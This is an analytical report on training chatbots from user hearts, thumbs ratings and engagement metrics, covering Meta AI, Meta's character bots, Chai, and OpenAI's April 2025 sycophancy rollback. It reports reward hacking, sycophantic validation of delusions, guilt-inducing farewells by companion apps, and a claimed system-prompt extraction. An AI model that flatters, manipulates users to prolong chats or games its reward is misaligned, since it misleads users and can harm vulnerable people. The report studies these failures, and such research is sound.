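The goodbyes account for little of the gain in hearts. The aggressive version added a goodbye to about 2.1% of messages. If each of those messages was twice as likely as average to earn a heart, the overall heart rate would rise by about 2%, far short of the 28% increase. Most of the increase probably came from the brighter tone and from other ways of closing a conversation.

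Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because the moderate one did not repeat itself. But the moderate version's use of "bye" also nearly tripled. In one example that they call "reward-hacky", a user greets the chatbot, and the higher-scoring reply says it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day.

### Refusals and facts

Users rarely give a chatbot a heart for refusing a request, even when it should refuse. Most valid refusals therefore enter the data as a 0, and the reward model learned to give some of them low scores. When a refusal protects someone outside the conversation, that person cannot react to it.

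The team tried to remove such examples with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. It then kept them and relied on the safety reward to counteract their effect. Han and colleagues generally found that hearts were negatively correlated with safety, though positively correlated with helpfulness.

Written feedback from users contains a similar bias. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chatbot conversations. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. The researchers read these prompts and found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an inappropriate request, sometimes to encourage it to go further. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were about as common before praise as before complaints. The greater danger of a reward based on approval may therefore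 be that it reinforces harmful compliance.

The reward model also did poorly at telling accurate answers from false ones, although users often gave hearts to factual answers they seemed to think were correct. Han and colleagues did not test why, but the data suggest some reasons. Users who don't know the answer to their question can mistake a fluent error for a correct answer. Many hearts come from conversations that contain few factual claims. Most correct answers get no heart, so they carry the same label as wrong ones. The team concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

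Training a chatbot to sound warmer may also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five language models to reply more warmly, and their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The models also became more likely to confirm users' false beliefs, especially when users expressed sadness. Some models trained to be colder stayed as accurate or improved, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). These experiments trained for warmth directly, not through heart reactions, so they do not show that Meta's versions became less accurate. Meta's published metrics for its three versions cannot rule this out, because they include no test of factual accuracy.

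### One message in a thousand

As many as 100,000 people could have supplied the hearts in the training data, compared with OpenAI's forty contractors, but the larger group was self-selected.

Few chatbot users rate the answers they get. In *Reading Between the Lines*, a 2025 paper on a coding assistant called Cider Chat, users gave a thumbs up or down on about 0.6% of turns. Meta AI's hearts are rarer still. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) explain in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that collecting more ratings does not solve the problem, because whether someone rates an answer depends on how good it was, which is what the ratings are supposed to measure. People respond when an answer delights them or, more often, when something goes wrong, but hearts record only the delight.

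Hearts are also concentrated in certain kinds of conversation: what Han and colleagues call AI bonding, recommendations and personal writing. In the A/B test, the largest gains among the main uses came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A user who gets the tax rule they asked for has little reason to send a heart. But the same model answers both kinds of user, so a manner it learns largely from companionship conversations can carry over to its answers about tax.

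People who never press the heart are still in the data, but every reply they receive counts as a 0, however much they liked it. Somebody who gives a heart every day produces thirty times as many positive labels as somebody who gives one a month.

Han and colleagues do not report the heart reactions by age, sex or country. Indirect evidence suggests that some groups count more than others. *Through a Gender Lens*, a 2017 study of 134,419 Android phone users, found that women were more likely than men to use emojis, though this may not hold for reactions to a chatbot. People in the European Union were probably missing altogether, because Meta announced only in April 2025, in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans*, that it would soon start training on their interactions with its AI.

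*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposes learning from what users write next, which is one way around the shortage of reactions. With Cider Chat, researchers could look for signs of satisfaction in about 83% of user messages, since every message after the first in a conversation follows a reply. However, when Liu and colleagues used the content of users' complaints to improve a model, it did better on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

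### Several rewards and a moderate weight

Han and colleagues say that using the heart score alone would give too much weight to a narrow dimension, mainly positive tone. They propose also rewarding helpfulness and safety, and trying several heart weights until the side effects are tolerable. The moderate version offers some support for this approach. It achieved about 35% of the aggressive version's gain in hearts with 28% of its loss in helpfulness, and without the repeated goodbyes.

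That trade-off is only slightly better, and it depends on the less certain of the two gains. The experiment also does not show why helpfulness fell. Han and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a fixed optimisation budget, in which more training on hearts leaves less for everything else. Alternatively, the replies that earn the most hearts may be less helpful, even if hearts and helpfulness usually go together. A control version with the same extra weight on a harmless third reward would help to separate these explanations.

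Later work on Ash, a mental health chatbot, supports the use of several signals. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) rewarded single kinds of user behaviour and tested the results on simulated users. Rewarding agreement produced more of it, but users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. Rewarding long messages drew out distress and rumination. A mixture of 26 signals avoided both problems, and a model trained on a mixture brought more real users back in a live test. Balancing the rewards made reward hacking less likely but did not prevent it. When the team used reinforcement learning on the same mixture, the chatbot's replies grew from 116 to 253 words with little added content.

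Meta grew more cautious in its later work on character chatbots. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) judged models of user signals unsuitable for direct optimisation. OpenAI also had trouble with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT in April 2025.

Problems of this kind are hard to spot in advance because there are no written criteria for giving a heart. When InstructGPT hedged too much, OpenAI's researchers could look for the cause in their instructions to annotators. Han and colleagues had to read samples of replies and guess, which they concede does not scale and misses subtler changes. To fix the goodbyes, they suggest optimising for hearts only among replies that also score highly on helpfulness. This would probably stop the chatbot from answering gibberish with a goodbye, but the helpfulness score comes from annotators, whose judgement the hearts were supposed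 to replace.

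## Meta's character chatbots and engagement as the goal

Hearts were one of three rewards in Meta AI. For another product, AI Studio, Meta's stated goal was engagement, meaning how often and how much people use a product. AI Studio lets people create characters, share them and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. Nie and colleagues describe how Meta developed fifteen versions of the language model behind these characters, starting from Llama 3.1. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and eight followed between August 2024 and spring 2025. Nie and colleagues point out that developers can check a model's answers in mathematics or programming objectively, whereas the aims of a social chatbot are ambiguous and subjective.

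### Breadth and depth

Meta measured engagement over the seven days of each A/B test. Breadth is how regularly people use the characters. The team worked out the share of days on which each user was active and averaged these shares over all n users in the group:

breadth = (1/n) · Σᵢ (days on which user i was active / 7)

Depth is how much the active users use them. If Sᵢ is user i's total activity during the week, for example the number of messages sent, then

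depth = Σᵢ Sᵢ / (number of users with Sᵢ > 0)

Each reported lift is the percentage by which the group with the new version exceeds the group with the old one. Meta doesn't give the underlying levels. If people typically used characters on two days a week and active users sent 50 messages, the paper's largest lifts (8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth) would raise these to 2.18 days and about 60 messages.

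Because depth leaves out people who did nothing, it can rise when light users leave. Suppose five users send 50 messages each and five send 10, an average of 30. If two of the light users leave, the average for the rest is 35, although nobody has written more. Breadth would fall, so it helps to read the two together.

Both formulas measure only activity, so ten messages from a user enjoying a story add as much to depth as ten from a user correcting a character that keeps forgetting the plot.

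### From engagement to a reward

A week's use can't serve directly as the reward for a single reply, so Meta trained reward models as a stand-in. After the launch, a new version appeared every three to six weeks. Each cycle had five steps:

1. Meta samples recent conversations, filters them for privacy and safety, and removes near-duplicates. No character may supply more than 3% of the sample.
2. Trained annotators read a character's description and a conversation, then choose the more engaging of two replies. Some chat with the character themselves. Annotators also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies.
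3. The team trains Bradley-Terry reward models on these choices, and separate models to predict users' reactions.
4. It tunes the chatbot by supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.
5. Versions that pass offline checks go into a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

Users' behaviour therefore determines whether a version has succeeded, but most of the reward comes from annotators' opinions about what is engaging. Those opinions vary a lot. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies. A reward model trained on their choices predicted a randomly chosen annotator's verdict only 60% of the time, up from 59% before this training. On pairs where all three agreed, it was right 71% of the time.

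The choice of prompts also mattered. Meta trained one model on conversations with the latest version and another on conversations with older versions. The first model had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth, which fits Anthropic's earlier experience with weekly updates. When the team tried to find difficult prompts by picking those with low reward scores, it got four times too many romantic and role-play chats, because the reward model scored long conversations lower. The team now picks prompts whose replies vary most in score.

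### Eight public versions

The table shows each public version's engagement gains and its win rate, which is how often the reward model scored its reply above the previous version's. Internal prompts come from conversations that Meta's teams and contractors had with the characters.

| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
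| 8 | Aug 2024 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | Sep 2024 | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | Sep 2024 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | Oct 2024 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | Nov 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | Jan 2025 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | Feb 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | Mar 2025 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

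Seven of the eight versions raised depth, and six of those also raised breadth. Nie and colleagues count seven as improvements on both measures, but version 8 slightly lowered breadth. For four of the six (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14), the 95% confidence intervals for both measures lie above zero.

Because Meta assigned users at random, these are good estimates of each release's effect in its first week. Some of the gains came from pictures rather than better-tuned conversation. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over text-only versions, about as much as the whole release gained. Version 10 began to send pictures unasked, which Nie and colleagues call the main driver of engagement in that release.

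### Version 12

In the A/B test of version 12, engagement depth fell by 2.9% (confidence interval −5.6% to −0.2%) and breadth hardly changed. The reward model had scored version 12's replies above the previous version's on 70.7% of user prompts, compared with 50% to 65% for a typical successful version. On internal prompts the win rate was only 43.7%, which should have been a warning.

This is reward hacking. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards replies on which the reward model was unreliable, and the new version had overfitted to the user conversations used to build the reward model. They also blame aggressive use of emojis and say they changed the annotation guidelines and training data to reduce it. But their appendix shows no obvious spike in emojis, which appear in 16.7% of version 12's replies and 20.2% of version 10's.

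The team then decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%, and to treat a large gap between win rates on user and internal prompts as a warning sign. In effect, the ceiling limits optimisation so that developers stop before the reward model's errors dominate.

Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to these limits, but according to their appendix, version 14 won 68.1% on user prompts, above the 65% ceiling. It also had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 had exceeded the ceiling too and done well. The ceiling is therefore a rule of thumb drawn from one failure. The gap between the two sets of prompts looks like the better warning sign, because it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other public version.

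### Tone, refusals and benchmarks

The characters became more cheerful, lectured less and followed their creators' instructions better. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, and the share free of preaching rose from 76% in version 4 to 95% in version 11. In mildly adversarial chats, violations of the creators' instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. The average reply shrank from 52 tokens to 45 over the fifteen versions, so longer answers cannot explain the gains in engagement.

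On user prompts, needless refusals fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 14.9% in version 14, then rose to 20.4% in version 15. The main text gives a fall to under 5%, but the appendix contradicts this. Nie and colleagues publish no matching figure for how often the characters agreed to something they should have refused, which would be useful to know because Meta AI's safety violations rose when Meta trained it on hearts.

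Tuning for social chat reduced the model's general ability somewhat. Version 7 scored 79.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 83.6% for the Llama model it came from. It scored 50.5% against 68.0% on a test of harder mathematics, and 66.6% against 86.0% on short programming problems. By version 14, general knowledge had recovered to 84.5% and mathematics partly, to 58.7%, but programming had dropped further, to 55.8%. Few people need a role-play character to write code, but they may well need it to respond sensibly when they are distressed or mistaken, which these benchmarks don't test.

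### Why user signals stayed out of reinforcement learning

Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, react with a love, thumbs-up or thumbs-down emoji, or write feedback. In a small study, predictions of continuing and of a thumbs up agreed well with the annotator-based reward model. Nie and colleagues still found the models of user behaviour unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning because of four biases.

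Users often skipped the thumbs up when a character asked a clarifying question and gave it to the concrete answer that followed, so the model favoured wordy replies over questions. As with Meta AI's hearts, users also tended to give a thumbs up as a conversation closed, and Nie and colleagues compare the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem.

A model can also predict reactions without judging the reply. The balance of positive and negative reactions varied greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could make predictions by recognising the type of chat. It also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. Such a model may be little help in choosing between two replies to the same message. It may also be exploitable, because if romantic chats get more positive reactions, a reply could score higher just by steering the chat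 towards romance.

Meta therefore used these predictions to help select replies for fine-tuning. For each new fine-tuning set, existing models wrote several replies to a prompt, and the team kept the highest-scoring one if it cleared a threshold. The predicted chances of a thumbs up and of the user continuing the conversation served as additional scores in this ranking. This method is gentler than reinforcement learning because, as with best-of-N, it can only pick from replies that an existing model has already written, whereas reinforcement learning can keep moving towards whatever raises the score.

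Removing a bias from the reward model may not keep it out of the chatbot's replies. In another experiment, Meta hid all emojis from the reward model, yet the average number per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot's tendency to copy the style of earlier messages, so they now clean up the training prompts as well.

### English answers to Hindi speakers

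The reward model built on annotators' choices scored English replies too highly when the user had written in Hindi. Characters answered Hindi speakers in English or added unrequested translations. Nie and colleagues do not explain how this bias arose. To correct it, they collected extra comparisons for Hindi prompts and tuned the chatbot on failures from live conversations. On a deliberately hard test set, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and unrequested translations from 64.4% to 1.1%.

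Another problem measured in the appendix was fixed less completely. Version 13 answered in the right language 62% of the time for Hindi and 45% for Hindi written in Latin letters. Version 15 did so 86% and 87% of the time, so about one reply in seven was still in the wrong language.

Version 13 also had the largest gain in depth. An average over all users can rise a lot while one group gets poor service, especially if that group is small or has few alternatives.

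### Chai Research and thirty-day retention

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, tuned for engagement before Meta did. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) took labels from users' behaviour instead of from annotators. One rule labelled a reply as engaging if the user continued the conversation, and another if the user did not press the button for a different reply. A small reward model learned to predict the label, and the app then used best-of-N with N = 4, generating four replies and showing the user the one that scored highest. The chatbot was a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels and other literature.

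The company gave each version to a separate group of new users and followed them for thirty days. The table shows the changes relative to a chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing people back. Irvine and colleagues do not explain why, but a reply can plausibly prolong a conversation without giving someone a reason to return next month. Meta's seven-day tests were too short to detect such a difference.

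Conversation length also depended on more than what the chatbot wrote. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, and two seconds by 6%. Users' star ratings were a weak guide because 84% of them were the maximum four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length.

### Does engagement show benefit?

Engagement is a natural measure for a product meant to entertain. People choose to spend time on chatbots that they could spend on something else, so those who keep coming back presumably expect to get something out of it. Engagement can also be measured for every user, while only one Meta AI message in a thousand got a heart. There is some evidence of wider benefits too. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots respond to users' one-sided attachment, cites research in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human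 contact did.

But people can stay for reasons other than enjoyment. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly on six popular companion apps, including Chai, Replika and Character.ai, and then said goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion responded with an emotional tactic, such as trying to make the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

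In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased engagement after users said goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger accounted for the effect, not enjoyment. The tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app. In a seven-day test, a measure like depth would count the angry messages as a gain, but some users might not leave until after the test ended. The study did not cover Meta's characters or show that training on engagement produced the tactics. Companies could, for example, have written them into the characters' instructions.

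*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of what happens as people get used to a friendly chatbot. The researchers altered the internal activations of Llama 3.1 to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user, and assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions. Participants had a short conversation with the chatbot every weekday for four weeks.

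At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Users of these versions felt sadder when conversations ended than users of the colder versions did, and this gap widened. Their emotional and social health was no better. Across the trial, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, one more would show this pattern.

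Participants were told when to chat, so the trial can't show how much they would have used the chatbot by choice. It does show that early appeal doesn't reliably predict later appeal, which is a problem for any company that judges a release by its first week.

Evidence from people who chose to use companions is less conclusive about cause. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up heavier social use of the chatbot tended to have lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. The associations were small, and the survey measured chatbot use and in-person contact at the same time, so loneliness may be as much a cause of chatbot use as a result of it.

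A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

This means that a company can't infer benefit from engagement, though it doesn't establish that companion chatbots harm the typical user. Nie and colleagues describe Meta's product as centred on entertainment, social connection and wellbeing, but they report no measure of wellbeing. Meta could have asked a sample of users in each A/B test how they were doing, then asked again some months later. The figures also leave out people outside the chat, such as friends who see less of a user because of it.

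### What the law requires

Laws in force in 2026 mostly regulate disclosure and safety, and leave companies free to optimise for engagement. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which seems to include Meta's characters. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* by the law firm Perkins Coie.

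Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol for suicidal users. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft would have required reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". It would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which slot machines use. The enacted law contains neither provision. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the state passed more child-protection laws in September 2026, including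 limits on chatbot sessions.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban, with the same harm test, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. A chatbot's guilt-inducing farewell might count as manipulative, but getting a user to send a few extra messages would rarely cause significant harm, and the Act does not prohibit engagement as a training goal.

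## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and its withdrawal

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with a version trained partly on users' ratings. It released the update to everyone who used the model, whereas Meta tried its chatbots trained on heart reactions on samples of users. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. The company published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and on 2 May a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Reporters later interviewed staff, whose accounts differ from OpenAI's on some points.

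### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Over the weekend, users posted screenshots of extravagant praise from ChatGPT while the company monitored early use. On Sunday Altman conceded that ChatGPT's personality had become "too sycophant-y and annoying" over the last couple of updates.

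Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted both versions. The old prompt told the chatbot to match the user's "vibe" and tone, and the new one told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday 28 April, OpenAI started returning users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, and the rollback took around 24 hours.

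Some of the praise was for absurd business ideas. When a user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential", according to a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. VentureBeat described a Reddit post in which ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius and suggested investing $30,000.

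Other replies could have done harm. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* that ChatGPT answered "That's incredibly powerful" to a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". Another user, whose account often criticises AI companies, tested the chatbot by posing as someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family, who they said was sending radio signals through the walls. According to VentureBeat, ChatGPT praised the user for "standing up for yourself and taking control of your own life".

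Users shared these screenshots because they were striking, and ChatGPT can answer the same message differently each time. An editor at The Verge who entered the text from one of them got a more measured reply. The screenshots therefore can't show how common such answers were, and OpenAI's two posts don't give a rate. But OpenAI did confirm the general pattern, writing that the update was "noticeably more sycophantic" and that, besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

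### A weaker check on flattery

In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. According to its second, the update combined several changes, including some intended to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of users and more recent data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new reward probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

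Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but such changes can add up to a problem. Suppose a frank answer and a flattering one start out equally likely, the frank one leads by 0.3 points of reward, and the optimisation pressure β is 10. Under the formula for the optimal policy, the chatbot flatters the user about 5% of the time. A change that cuts the lead to 0.2 raises this to 12%, which reviewers might not notice. Three such changes in total remove the lead, and the chatbot flatters half the time. The primary reward favours the frank answer as much as before, but the other signals cancel out that preference.

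OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It could have tested the explanation directly by training the same update without the thumbs reward and comparing the two models, but neither post reports such a test. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted in July that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

The New York Times investigation reports that teams at OpenAI examined the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. However, if the reward based on thumbs ratings was new in April, it can't fully explain what Altman complained about, because his complaint covered the last couple of updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the late-March version to which OpenAI returned its users. OpenAI's first post also describes thumbs ratings as a normal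 part of training, so it is unclear how much their role changed in April.

The system prompt may have contributed too. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". The prompt was probably a smaller factor than training, since OpenAI changed it and still had to withdraw the model. The company later wrote that system prompts affect a model's outputs less than training changes do.

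Georgetown Law describes the episode as reward hacking. The term fits in that approval rose without a matching improvement in the answers. But Meta AI's goodbyes came from a reward model that rewarded a feature common in well-liked conversations, even though it wasn't why users liked them. Many of OpenAI's test users, by contrast, preferred the more flattering model, so predicting their ratings more accurately would not have solved the problem.

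### Why the review missed it

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model offline on abilities such as mathematics and coding, and on its personality and general usefulness. Safety tests focused on harm by malicious users, with some questions on suicide and health. Staff also tried the model, and OpenAI ran its usual A/B test. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, includes an instruction not to flatter users. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

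Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, describe how OpenAI chose the version it released. Engineers built many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a candidate called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user in over-the-top language.

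Accounts differ on how clearly staff warned OpenAI. The company says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the New York Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. By both accounts, some testers had doubts but users in the trial liked the model. OpenAI went with the users, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

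The A/B test was a poor check on the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it relied on much the same kind of judgement. If people reward flattery when they rate answers, they will probably also favour a flattering model in a trial. Anthropic's weekly updates had a similar limitation.

People may also prefer flattering answers in side-by-side comparisons but tire of them when every answer flatters, as the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, guessed. Piper compared the update to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that won taste tests and then annoyed Coca-Cola's customers. This would explain why OpenAI's test users liked HH while its most vocal users hated it within a day or two. Alternatively, the two groups may have been different people.

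Averages can also hide harm to a few users. After August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, though this does not show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms. At that rate, a trial with 100,000 people would include about 70 of them. Their ratings would hardly affect the average, and some might give high ratings to replies that encouraged their delusions. Among 800 million weekly users, the same rate amounts to 560,000 people.

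### Local user preference optimization

ChatGPT also asks some users to choose between two answers. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI gathered millions of these choices a day and trained on them using a method known internally as "local user preference optimization". The article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), also reported that staff had warned about the approach.

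This adds to OpenAI's own account, in which the company mentions only thumbs ratings as a reward based on user feedback and describes side-by-side preferences as a measure in A/B tests. If OpenAI used side-by-side preferences both as a reward and in testing, users' immediate preferences shaped the model and also helped decide whether to release it. Earlier training on these preferences could also help explain why the March version was already sycophantic, though no published test shows that it contributed.

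Side-by-side choices have advantages over hearts and thumbs. The user compares two answers to the same message, which suits the Bradley-Terry model, and a missing rating doesn't count as a bad one. But the choice only shows what the user prefers on first reading. Someone choosing between praise for a business plan and a list of its flaws doesn't yet know whether the business will fail.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to want more of this data. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team that runs ChatGPT. A spokesperson told the New York Times that the company pays attention to returning users because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. A linked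 memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

Altman followed in December with a "code red" memo, in which he asked for "better use of user signals". Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, writes that Altman also wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' choices between two models' answers. Tangermann interprets the memo as a push for more engagement, even if that means more sycophancy. The worry is reasonable, but the memo is not enough to confirm it, because a company can train on more user feedback and still penalise flattery.

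### Measurements after the rollback

OpenAI promised on 2 May to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, said that fully addressing sycophancy would require deeper changes to how companies develop and train models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned that telling a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it to be less obvious about it.

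OpenAI changed its training process for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, based on a random sample of answers, sycophancy was 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users.

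These are large reductions, and the second pair of figures comes from real conversations. But OpenAI decided what counted as sycophancy, trained the model against a score for it and then reported the improvement. If the training score and the tests both miss the same kinds of sycophancy, the model could have learned the subtler flattery that Adler described. The percentages are also relative, so they do not show how many answers were still sycophantic.

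Later tests focused on people in distress or emotionally dependent on the chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut undesirable replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. In OpenAI's own tests, the next model, GPT-5.1, did slightly worse than the October version on mental health and emotional reliance.

OpenAI's release of an updated ChatGPT model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in August 2026 bears on its promise to block launches. *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that 90.1% of the model's replies in difficult simulated conversations complied with the company's policy on self-harm, down from 96.7% for its predecessor, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model, noting that undesirable replies had not increased in its online experiments.

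As in April 2025, results from real users outweighed a warning sign from another test. But this time OpenAI was counting bad replies instead of asking whether users liked the model. The simulations were also deliberately hard, and the new model still did better than one released in May, which scored 85.2%. The document includes results for emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy, so readers can't compare the model's sycophancy with GPT-5's.

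### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it immediately cut off access to GPT-4o. Platformer reported a very large backlash from users, and the company brought the older model back. Some people said GPT-5 was colder and they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, along with several other models. GPT-4o still scored highest for sycophancy among the company's models, according to Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*.

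A small group of users campaigned against the removal. One wrote that any model can say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said that in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 it had considered users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and it offered settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

The protests do not prove that users want what is bad for them. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Newgas argues that OpenAI could conclude from the GPT-5 backlash either that sycophancy is frightening and the company should avoid it, or that much of a model's popularity depends on it. But Newgas also thinks the company botched the launch, leaving users with lower limits and less capable models. People could object to that, or to the sudden loss of a familiar tool, without wanting flattery.

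The protesters had also used GPT-4o for months, so their preference was more considered than a thumbs up or a choice between two answers. Many of them asked for warmth, which is not the same as agreement. A chatbot can be kind to someone and still tell them that their business plan is poor. But Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments with warmer models suggest that the two may be hard to separate in practice.

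Showing that the protesters' wishes conflicted with their interests would require comparing how they fared with and without GPT-4o, and nobody has published such a comparison. The closest evidence is a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

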